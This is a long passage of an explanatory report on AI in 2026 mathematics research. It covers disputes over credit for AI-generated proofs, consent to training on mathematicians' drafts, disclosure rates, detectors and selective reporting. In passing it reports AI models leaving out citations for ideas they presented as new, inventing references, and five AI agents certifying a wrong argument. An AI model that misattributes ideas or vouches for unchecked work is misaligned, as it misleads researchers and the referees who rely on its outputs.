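Miller suggests that OpenAI may have been careless, or that its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it can't find the right citations. He writes that he would like to believe the second explanation. In Scientific American, however, he said that the company was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. The missing reference alone can't show intent, and an easily discovered omission in a heavily publicized paper looks more like negligence than concealment.

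#### Non-sofic groups

The other disputed result concerns groups, which are sets of objects that can be combined according to certain rules, such as the symmetries of a shape. According to the Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest, a group is sofic if every finite part of its multiplication table can be approximated as accurately as you like by rearrangements of a finite set. Mathematicians had wondered for more than 25 years whether every group is sofic, and the model constructed one that isn't.

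Its key step combined two earlier results. Gábor Kun, who works at the institute, had proved in 2016 that the networks approximating certain groups break into well-connected pieces after a negligible change. In 2019, Kun and Andreas Thom showed that a good approximation on one such piece severely restricts which other groups can interact with the group being approximated. The model matched Kun's separate pieces and extracted one to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. It then added a group that violates the restriction.

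Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the result was less novel than it had first appeared, but that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas correctly. The Rényi Institute, which has an interest in Kun receiving credit, confirms that the manuscript identifies the two results as the main inputs to this part of the proof. Mathematicians routinely build proofs on cited theorems, so this case involves neither copying nor omission.

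Fournier-Facio mainly objected to the publicity. OpenAI originally said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", as Willison (2026) recorded on the day of the release. Nobody had found a non-sofic group before, so the statement could be defended on a narrow reading. But the model's proof depended on a 2019 theorem, and readers of the announcement would not have guessed that anyone had recently made useful progress.

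#### What OpenAI corrected

OpenAI replaced the sentence about the lack of progress. The announcement now says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". According to *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post highly critical of the company, OpenAI kept the original date and added no note about the change. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper that week.

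One of these updates may have added the missing preprint. *ThanksNOTgiving* says that the paper cites Cohn and Miller's work once, for a preliminary step, although the version released on 1 August didn't list it. Such a citation would correct the bibliography but wouldn't address Miller's main point, that an idea presented as the model's own had come from the preprint. Miller had still not received a reply from OpenAI by 16 August.

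The headline in Scientific American attributes the charge of misconduct to "experts", but Miller is the only person quoted who makes it. Fournier-Facio demands that OpenAI, as a full participant in research, meet the same academic standards as everyone else. He and the mathematicians who proved the earlier theorems also kept working with the new result. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists Kun and Thom's strengthening of part of the argument and a further non-sofic group constructed by Fournier-Facio.

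### How common the omissions are

Miller called the problem systematic, but he stopped looking after the second page of OpenAI's account. Two of the ten results drew public complaints, and only the complaint about the sphere packing result correctly identified a missing citation. The other eight could also have missing citations, because it is unclear how many specialists checked them for uncredited ideas.

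Famous cases are a poor guide to how often AI-generated proofs leave published work uncited. Dozens of experts who know the related literature examine the proof of a celebrated theorem, so they find omissions within days. The same omission in the proof of a minor lemma may never be noticed. On the other hand, journalists have no reason to write about an AI proof with a complete bibliography.

First Proof's third batch comes closer to a count, because its reviewers assessed attribution in every answer they read. They found inadequate citations in six of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers, which supports the Declaration's word "frequently", at least for text straight from a model. With only ten answers, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine in ten. The figures also don't apply directly to published papers, whose authors can search for missing sources before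 they submit.

A fair comparison with mathematicians would need specialists to look for uncredited sources in human and AI papers without knowing which was which.

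## The Navier–Stokes dispute and the use of mathematicians' work without consent

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, two mathematicians were already pursuing a similar strategy. They had published none of their work until the night before the announcement, but they had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those drafts. The company denies that recent drafts had any influence, and outsiders cannot check this.

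### A strategy from Madrid

Both teams used a strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered in a 2021 doctoral dissertation supervised by Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba build a flow out of infinitely many layers. Each layer behaves well and needs only a smooth outside force, but the combined flow blows up. By 2023 they had used this method to show that a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. But the layers' forces did not add up to a smooth force, which the Millennium Prize Problem requires.

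Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but Buckmaster describes the project in a public statement as "a purely personal collaboration" with no official involvement by either employer. They used several language models, including Anthropic's Claude and, through Codex, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, and they confirmed it in Lean a week later. Buckmaster calls the first AI-generated version the most horrendous proof he has ever read, and the pair wanted to spend weeks making it readable before publishing anything.

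### From a rumour to a proof in four days

Buckmaster's statement and OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), largely agree on the order of events. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* adds the time of Buckmaster's post, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a later denial by OpenAI.

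| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI staff hear that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician about the rumours; the reply asks for details "to avoid competing" and offers computing power | Buckmaster |
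| 5 September | The agents finish their proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean version, contacts the pair and speaks to Buckmaster twice | OpenAI; Buckmaster |
| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. | Buckmaster posts the pair's results and his statement | Scientific American |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof about 12 hours later | Quanta Magazine |
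| 9 September | OpenAI says that recent Codex prompts cannot have influenced its system | Smithsonian Magazine |

Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour. The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes. The pair had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force and believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it learned this only on 6 September, when its own proof was finished.

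According to the company, separate groups of agents received different versions of each open problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful insights between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents.

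### Did OpenAI hear about the method?

The contents of the rumour are unclear. OpenAI mentions only the claim that two problems had been solved. Buckmaster writes that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached the company. He also argues from the method, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to produce a blow-up with a smooth force. He thinks a model given only the problem statement would not arrive at this approach in a few days.

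But alternatives C and D of the official problem allow a force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's manuscript cites. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. You would expect this similarity if both teams had started from the same published papers.

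Conflicting accounts of which problems OpenAI tackled first give Buckmaster's suspicion some support. He says he learned during the calls on 6 September that OpenAI had started with the unforced problem, but the company's announcement implies that agents worked on all four alternatives from the beginning. If staff added the forced versions later, what they had heard in the meantime would matter. OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts, so it could settle this point by publishing them with their dates.

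The prompts would also show how much people contributed. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. Both could be right, since staff who knew little about fluids still decided which problems to pursue and which results to share between groups.

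### Did the model learn from the drafts?

OpenAI's agents could have looked up the drafts while they worked, or the company could have used them earlier to train a model. OpenAI denies the first possibility, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, added that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web.

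OpenAI's answer about training changed within a day. Its announcement said it was unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, but that the company could not rule this out. De-identification removes details such as names, which does not make a lemma any less useful. On 9 September the company told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

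The two statements are compatible if the first was about older data. The denial goes back two months from 9 September, to early July, so it covers the August breakthrough but not drafts from earlier in the project, when the pair were working through the literature and improving preliminary results. Those drafts couldn't have contained the finished Euler proof, but they might have contained useful partial steps.

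Buckmaster wrote in his statement that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. He later went further in a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, saying there is no evidence that the company used the drafts, but that the method and timing strongly suggest it.

The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI used the drafts, because the rumour alone explains why the company started when it did. Copying the drafts would also not explain OpenAI's Euler result, which covers the case without a force. The pair had not solved that case in August, and Bubeck says the proof used totally different means. The published papers are therefore a more likely source for OpenAI's method, but only the company's word rules out the drafts.

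TNW lists three facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from those plans, and what the agents' logs contain. Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply the first of these. Buckmaster says he paid OpenAI from his own research funds, but doesn't say what kind of account he had. An independent auditor would also need a dated record of the training data for the internal model and any earlier model it was built on.

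The suspicion about training would be wrong if the drafts were not in that data, but even if they were, it would be unclear whether they had made any difference. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without them, and a company is unlikely to pay for that to settle a dispute over credit.

OpenAI faces a similar suspicion about its August proof that non-sofic groups exist. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, relays a report that Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believe the model absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about the problem. The model could instead have started from a theorem that Kun and Thom published in 2019, since the proof openly relied on it. Torres thinks this suggests a pattern, but nobody can test either suspicion, so the two together don't establish one.

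### The offers of 6 September

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two proposals. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster would post the Euler result and then write a Navier–Stokes paper alone, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author.

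Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says the conversation was about a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of it. He adds that he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. Bubeck's and Buckmaster's accounts are closer than the headlines suggested, because Buckmaster's second proposal also concerns the Navier–Stokes paper.

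They differ more over tone. Buckmaster writes that when he said he would go public if OpenAI released its result in the way it proposed, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has apologised for what he calls an extremely poor choice of words and says he retracted the remark immediately. By Buckmaster's account, he asked how going public could ruin an academic's career, and Bubeck answered that there was no need to be "nice" if Buckmaster didn't want that. Buckmaster declined both proposals.

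### Why the usual priority rules fit badly

Mathematicians normally give priority to the first person to make a complete proof public. People who find a proof independently at about the same time often share the credit, and everyone cites the ideas they built on. These conventions still work for the public parts of the dispute. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the forced Euler result and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

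These conventions are based on the assumption that a rumour reveals little. A rival who heard that a problem was nearly solved would still need the right idea and months of work, which usually gave the original authors time to finish. Although the rumour was wrong, OpenAI had a proof four days after hearing it, at a computing cost that Bubeck estimated at several million dollars. For a company that can try many approaches at once, news that a problem may be within reach is valuable in itself because it shows where to spend money.

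In these conditions, authors who take time to explain a proof well risk losing the credit for the next one. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results early because of this pressure, and Buckmaster apologised for an Euler paper that "can only be described as AI slop". Other mathematicians may respond by keeping their work secret, even from colleagues who could have found errors or suggested improvements.

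A sealed record could help a little. On 22 August the pair could have published a digital fingerprint of their Lean file, a short code computed from its contents, without revealing the proof itself. Showing later that the file matched the code would have proved that they had the Euler proof by that date. This would have protected their claim to the Euler result, but it would not have stopped anyone with more computing power from solving Navier–Stokes first.

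OpenAI also sells research tools to the people it competes with. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* asks whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries. Huiberts, in *Community and Company*, accuses OpenAI of "scooping their own customers", a complaint that doesn't depend on whether OpenAI stole drafts. Huiberts argues that whoever proves a theorem takes on a duty to explain it, including which steps are new. A company that publishes a careless proof neglects this duty and takes the opportunity away from a customer who might have used the same tools to write a good paper.

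### What licences and service terms permit

The rules for private drafts differ from those for published papers. When mathematicians enter a draft into an AI service, the service's terms determine what the company may do with it. Axios reports that OpenAI by default does not train on what enterprise customers enter, and that users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training. Someone who never changes the setting on a personal account has therefore agreed to training without deliberately choosing to. Co-authors have even less control, because one of them can put a joint draft into a personal account without the others ever knowing.

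For published papers, copyright and licences matter instead. Authors choose a licence when they upload a paper to arXiv. The basic one lets arXiv distribute the paper permanently but gives others no general right to republish or adapt it. Authors can also choose a Creative Commons licence such as CC BY, which lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit the author. None of the options lets authors allow people to read a paper but refuse its use in AI training.

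A developer may not need a licence. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas, so anyone may use Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. However, training copies the wording, and the law on this varies between countries. Nature's *AI firms must play fair when they use academic data in training*, an editorial from August 2024, notes that the European Union and Japan have copyright exceptions for text and data mining in research. It adds that some scientists think commercial language models go well beyond what those exceptions were meant to allow. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether a use is fair.

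The Leiden Declaration's charge that developers violated copyright is therefore plausible for pirated copies but much harder to establish for papers they downloaded lawfully from arXiv.

Many journals also ask authors to transfer copyright or grant the publisher an exclusive licence. Depending on the wording, the publisher can then sell AI companies the right to train on an article without asking its author. STM, an association of scholarly publishers, asks in *Toward Responsible Use of Research Content in Generative AI* (2026) that AI tools respect attribution and the integrity of research. A publisher could agree with this and still want to sell a licence that the author would refuse. The opt-out that the Declaration recommends would give authors a say in such sales, but an opt-out in a journal contract would not cover a copy already on arXiv.

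### Gowers's objection

Gowers thinks the recommendation on consent suits a time when journals were the main way to share mathematics. In Gowers's view, authors who have made a paper public through arXiv "can hardly ask for it not to be used as training data", so the recommendation would apply only to the tiny fraction of articles that never appear there.

Gowers also asks which of an author's rights AI training violates. Mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their papers, so to object when a machine does the same, they would need a reason not to want machines to get better at mathematics. Gowers can imagine such reasons, including a threat to traditional mathematical practice and the possibility that mathematical ability will carry over to much more dangerous kinds of reasoning, but finds the question more complicated than the Declaration makes it appear.

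The Leiden Declaration could answer that people who learn from a paper are expected to cite it when they use its ideas, and a colleague can ask them where an idea came from. A model's outputs often omit these sources. Sylvie Delacroix, a digital-law scholar at King's College London, makes a similar point in the 2024 Nature editorial, which infoDOCKET (2024) excerpts. She says that AI tools rely on data from open-source movements but often ignore the accompanying expectations of reciprocity. This answer would be weaker if models became better at revealing their sources, which Gowers thinks is possible.

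In remarks quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Rodrigo Ochigame says that companies are using mathematicians' published work without their consent as "strategic training data" for general-purpose AI, and that this puts the mathematicians in a troubling ethical position. This objection would apply even if the companies cited the work. The Declaration mentions warfare and mass surveillance among the possible uses of such systems. A mathematician who would refuse to work on a weapon may therefore have unwittingly contributed to one by publishing a paper about prime numbers.

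This is a better answer to Gowers because it gives a reason to treat a machine differently from a student. But authors have never been able to stop anyone, including armies, from applying a published theorem. Opting out would also have little practical effect beyond easing the author's conscience, because a single paper changes a model only slightly and other authors will often have restated its main results.

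Gowers is probably right that a rule on consent would have little effect on published mathematics. His argument does not extend to private drafts, because their authors have not put them on the internet. Consent is also easier to enforce for drafts, since a company knows which accounts they come from and can exclude the drafts before training. The Declaration's statement that "material" should not be used without consent is broad enough to include drafts, but its proposed remedy concerns publishing agreements. A rule that AI companies may train on research drafts only if users opt in would have addressed Buckmaster's worry more directly.

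### Nature turns to the companies

In June, a *Nature* editorial said that the journal "wholeheartedly endorses both the declaration process and its conclusions". The editorial's title urged other fields to follow mathematicians in developing rules for AI use. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, *Nature* addressed the companies in an editorial of 16 September, *AI companies must work with the research community to protect attribution*. The Leiden Declaration's news page lists this editorial and a news article of 17 September by Davide Castelvecchi, *Who gets credit in the AI era?*, which quotes two of the Declaration's authors, Jim Portegies and Ursula Martin.

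The September title asks for more than Nature considered possible in 2024, when it wrote in an editorial that attribution is impossible if a model draws on millions of sources to produce an output. That is true if attribution means crediting every text that influenced the model, but it is much easier to credit the few papers whose strategy a proof follows. OpenAI did this in its manuscript by citing Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, but it named none of them in its announcement, which far more people would have read.

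## How AI use is disclosed in papers and announcements

Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how its agents reached the Navier–Stokes result, and readers of an ordinary preprint usually have to rely on the author's account of how the work was done. By August 2026, about a quarter of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged some use of AI, up from about one in twenty in March. The number of authors who used AI without saying so is much less certain.

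### Papers that declare AI use

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 preprints that arXiv listed under mathematics between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Jin and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to search each paper for statements about AI and support every finding with a quotation. It found such statements in 3,575 papers (11%). Of these, 1,712 reported what Jin and colleagues call substantive use, which covers proofs, problem formulation, formalization and other research help. The others mentioned only tasks such as editing, coding or literature searches.

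| Month in 2026 | Preprints | Declare any AI use | Declare substantive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| 1–20 August | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% |

A separate Epoch AI count, Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, gives similar totals, with 4% of preprints acknowledging AI use in April and 25% in August. But Abrishami found that only 6% of papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution, less than half of Jin and colleagues' August figure. Definitions probably explain much of the gap, since Jin and colleagues also count papers in which AI only formalized a proof that a person had found. Because the two counts agree on the total, it looks reliable, but the share of papers with a substantial AI contribution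 depends on what counts as substantial.

Jin and colleagues had not finished checking a sample by hand, and they give no error rate. They also report an average length of 1.93 pages for papers that average over 105,000 characters, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

Authors in other sciences seem far less likely to disclose AI use. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) describes a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of more than 5.2 million papers in 5,000 journals. About 70% of the journals had AI policies, according to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), but of the papers since 2023 that He and Bu examined in full text, only about 0.1% disclosed AI use. The comparison makes mathematicians look better than it should, because the study came out in March 2026, before most of the rise in the table.

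### Estimates of undeclared use

Some researchers look for AI use in the text itself. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained a program to tell human and AI writing apart. They took proofs and paragraphs from arXiv papers of 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For each passage, they gave the rest of the paper to one of fifteen language models and had it write the missing passage in the same style. They trained the program on tens of thousands of these pairs, then ran it on one random proof and one random paragraph from each paper in a monthly sample. In August 2026, it flagged 17.6% of the proofs in mathematics papers and 23.1% of the paragraphs.

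False alarms hardly affect these figures, since the program flagged only 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT, about one in 12,500. It is more likely to miss AI-written text than to flag human writing by mistake, particularly when the text comes from a model that wasn't in its training data. In a test with a smaller version, leaving a model out of the training data lowered the detection rate for that model's proofs by 11 percentage points on average. The detectors also can't reliably distinguish text written by AI from text only polished by it. They flagged between 17% and 42% of a set of human-written peer reviews that AI had polished.

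Measuring concealment would require comparing each flagged passage with its own paper's disclosure statement. The difference between 17.6% and the share of papers that declare AI use does not measure it, because an author whose proof the program flags may have disclosed the help in the acknowledgements.

Contaldi (2026) uses only arXiv's submission records, not AI detectors. Mathematics submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, had been growing by about 7% a year. In August 2026 they were 79% higher than a year earlier, and in September 108% higher. If every August paper above the old trend existed because of AI, AI would have played a part in at least 40% of that month's papers, well above the 25% that acknowledged it. That is a strong assumption. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, also found an unusual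 surge in mathematics, but stress that their comparison identifies the anomaly, not the share that AI caused. Still, the surge makes a good deal of undeclared use likely.

There is little survey evidence on how many mathematicians hide their use of AI. Contaldi cites a survey in which mathematicians had the lowest adoption of a popular AI coding agent in February 2026, just before the surge. *When disclosure rules are not enough* summarises a Nature survey of 5,229 academics, in which more than 90% accepted AI for editing and translation under at least some conditions, while text generation was more contested. Neither finding measures concealment among mathematicians. In October, Hagen (2026) invited mathematicians to describe their views and circumstances in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, but did not intend it as a rigorous survey. The answers are public, so anyone who conceals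 AI use has a good reason not to mention it there.

### Why a detector cannot trace an idea

Huang and colleagues' detectors responded to the style of a proof rather than its correctness. In their training data, proofs are labeled AI-generated if a model wrote the sentences, even though its prompt included the rest of the human-written paper. The detectors caught correct AI proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, and they flagged none of the human proofs that another model had marked as wrong.

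If a mathematician finds a proof alone and asks a model to write it up, a good AI-text detector will often flag it. If the model finds the proof and the mathematician writes it up by hand, the detector will probably not flag it, although AI contributed far more. The second case is realistic, since de Dios Pont and colleagues recovered a sound strategy from GPT-5.4's flawed proof. Analyzing the finished text could not reveal where such a strategy came from.

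Detectors also give different results. Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, caught only 32% of proofs by the strongest models when given text extracted from a PDF. Huang and colleagues' program, which analyzes an image of the page, caught 92%. The percentages in detectors' reports are also easy to misread. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that they are outputs of the detector, not independently established proportions of AI-generated text.

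### Invented references

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is better evidence of careless AI use, because whoever cited it evidently never opened the source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against databases of published work. Some real references always fail to match, for instance because of formatting errors, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models were widely used.

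By August 2025, excess non-existent references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv. At about thirty references per paper, that is roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. They were spread thinly across many papers. An estimated 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past moderators.

These figures cover all of arXiv, not just mathematics, and are more than a year old. The matching is also less reliable for heavily mathematical documents. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues counted only cited titles that don't exist. They left out real papers cited for claims the papers don't support, which they consider more common and harder to detect. First Proof's referees found such citations at decisive steps in AI proofs.

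An audit can also greatly overstate fabrication. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a citation fabrication rate of 17% in surveys of language-model research. Rereading the reference lists of 50 surveys from the source files lowered the rate to about 0.14%. The original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the citations.

### What real disclosures let a reader check

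In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao discloses AI use in one sentence that names no system and would take about a minute to write. Readers can't check any of it, but checking would gain them little because the essay's argument doesn't depend on what the software did.

Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals should require detailed disclosure, and opens with an example. The example names GPT-5.6 Sol, states that all the writing is human, and lists the model's tasks, down to supplying words that Kretschmer could remember only by their definitions. This level of detail takes a few more minutes to write and lets readers see what the model did and did not do.

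Research papers need detailed disclosures of AI use. Huang and colleagues name the Claude models that helped write their code, polished most of the main text and drafted most of the appendix, and say that the authors reviewed the results. Their main text is mostly human writing polished by AI, which their detectors struggle to classify, so the statement gives readers information that the detectors could not. Contaldi puts the disclosure in the abstract, where it is hard to miss. It states that a model gathered the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft under the author's direction.

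A vague disclosure can leave a referee unsure how much of a paper AI produced. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, recall that in September a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. A note at the end disclosed that AI had helped to prepare the paper. The referee suspected that AI had generated all of it, and the note neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

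The Banach-lattice study is a full article about how five mathematicians and their colleagues used AI over about five months. De Dios Pont and colleagues date their breakthrough to a visit between 19 and 25 March 2026 and name the model they used. They spent about six weeks extending the result with AI and think it would have taken as long by hand. They also report that the models usually produced nonsense, and that five independent AI agents once certified an argument that was completely wrong. Readers can check the theorems using the Lean proofs, but the article only summarises the AI conversations, so readers have to rely on the authors' account of who had which idea. Few mathematicians would have time to write a second article like this about every paper.

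Johannes Schmitt, who co-wrote the Declaration, labeled the passages in one paper as human or AI and supplied the prompts. Readers can give the same prompts to a model and see whether it produces anything similar. Providing the prompts takes almost no effort if the author has saved them. Labeling takes more discipline, because the author has to track the origin of each passage while writing. The labels show who wrote each passage, but not necessarily who thought of the argument in it.

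### A sample disclosure

The following example statement is for an invented paper about counting grid points in thin triangles. It uses the heading the Declaration proposes.

| Tool and computational resource disclosure (invented example) | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| I used GPT-6 Astra with web search from 3 to 21 October 2026. | Services change, so readers need the dates as well as the name. Web access means that the model could have read related papers. |
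| I stated Lemma 4 and showed that it implies the main theorem. The model suggested proving the lemma by induction on the triangle's width. | This credits the ideas separately from the wording. |
| Eleven attempts at the lemma failed. The twelfth had a gap, which I repaired. | Readers would otherwise overestimate how reliable the model was. |
| The model drafted Section 4 and I rewrote it. I wrote the other sections. | A referee knows where to look for the fluent but thin explanations common in AI proofs. |
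| Lean 4.34.0 checks Lemma 4 but not the main theorem. I checked both by hand. | Nobody will assume that the formal proof covers the whole paper. |
| I searched for earlier uses of this induction and cite the one I found. I may have missed others. | The Declaration asks authors to say when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily. |
| The subscription cost $200, and a numerical test took three hours on a laptop. | Other mathematicians can judge whether they could afford to repeat the work. |
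| The supplementary files contain the full conversations. | Readers can check the account of the model's suggestion and the failed attempts. |
| I am responsible for all arguments, results and citations. | The author accepts the blame for any errors, including the model's. |

An author who kept notes and saved the conversations could probably write this in less than an hour. Reconstructing twelve attempts several months later would take much longer and be less accurate. Many authors would be most reluctant to disclose the conversations, because these might reveal ideas they want to use in their next paper.

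### Results announced without a paper

Public announcements vary even more than papers in what they disclose. The table draws on Boldt's comparison of recent results, Scientific American's account of AlphaProof, and Hadari and Koberda's account of the Riemann proof.

| Result | Announced | Released at the time | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's solutions to three competition problems | 2024 | News of the result | Peer-reviewed account of the methods, more than a year later |
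| Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | 20 May 2026 | Proof, experts' companion paper and rewritten chain of thought | Lean proof, 26 June |
| Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks | 10 July 2026 | Proof, two-page prompt and Lean proof | |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 20 July 2026 | Counterexample on social media, with no explanation | Other people's explanations, from 21 July |
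| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | About 17 million lines of Lean | Certification, 21 November |

The delay in publishing AlphaProof's method kept other mathematicians from studying it, even though its success was already well known. Jim Portegies told Scientific American that with AI proofs "we retreat behind closed doors" because of commercial interest. Peer review may have caused part of the delay, but Google DeepMind could have posted a preprint in the meantime.

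The Riemann release let others check the theorem without trusting Levent Alpöge or Anthropic, but it included no paper for human readers. Hadari and Koberda conclude that certification allowed mathematicians to publicly justify accepting the theorem. Mathematicians could not yet explain why it was true. A Lean proof also doesn't record how many attempts failed, how much computing those attempts used, or what Alpöge and Claude each contributed. It addresses the Declaration's concern about unreliable proofs, but not its complaint about missing information.

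The cycle double cover release is the most useful of the five for someone who wants to learn the method. Boldt praises OpenAI for publishing the whole prompt, which instructed several agents to try different approaches and others to check their work for errors. Publishing the prompt took almost no effort, although competitors could now use it. OpenAI did not name the exact model version, and for the unit-distance result it withheld both the version and the prompt.

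### The incentive to hide AI use

*The Disclosure Tax* (2026), a July post from the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper. They worry that readers will judge them for using it, and rarely argue that the help was too minor to disclose.

Researchers who took part in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study not specific to mathematics, had similar concerns. They often saw disclosure as an honour system because nobody could verify what authors wrote. Several preferred to describe their AI use in abstract terms because of how readers might react, and one would "keep it high level". Fear of criticism can therefore lead authors to disclose AI use vaguely, as in the statement Hadari and Koberda's referee received, or not to disclose it at all.

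An author who discloses AI's role in a proof may face suspicion and a harsher referee, while one who says nothing runs little risk because a detector can't tell whether the idea came from AI. Some proposals for stricter standards would give authors another reason to keep quiet. Boldt, for example, argues that authors who report AI-produced results do less work than other mathematicians and should face a higher burden of proof. This would discourage disclosure, but it would also protect referees from large numbers of poor papers.

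Authors worried about criticism could admit to AI help with grammar and leave out help with a proof, but there is some evidence that fear doesn't silence everyone. In Jin and colleagues' data, among papers with a declaration about AI use, the share reporting substantive use rose from 29% in March to 58% in August. Hundreds of authors credited AI with part of their mathematics. The data can't show how many others were unwilling to do so, or why disclosure grew so quickly. New models appeared over the same months, the Declaration asked for disclosure on 2 June, and the stigma may have faded as more people spoke openly.

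Some mathematicians are also trying to press their colleagues to disclose AI use. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new paper in two arXiv categories from 14 to 18 September and recorded any AI statement. De Bie also wanted to contact a group of authors, "in a very polite way", about their responsibility to report their methods. A letter from a colleague may persuade someone who forgot to include a statement, but is less likely to persuade someone who left it out to avoid being judged by colleagues.

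## Which problems AI is used on and which results are reported

The Leiden Declaration warns that AI could tilt research towards the problems it handles well. If companies also announce successes and keep quiet about failures, outsiders will misjudge which problems AI handles well. A disclosure section can explain how an author obtained a proof, but nobody writes one for problems that a model failed to solve. In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians consider important, which counts against the simplest version of the worry about research being tilted. The evidence for selective reporting is stronger than the evidence for that tilt.

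### Why some problems suit AI

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning need problems whose solutions a program can score. Companies that want publicity also need problems with short statements, preferably ones mathematicians already call important. A conjecture about distances between points can meet both requirements, while the question of which definition would best unify two theories meets neither, although its answer might matter more.

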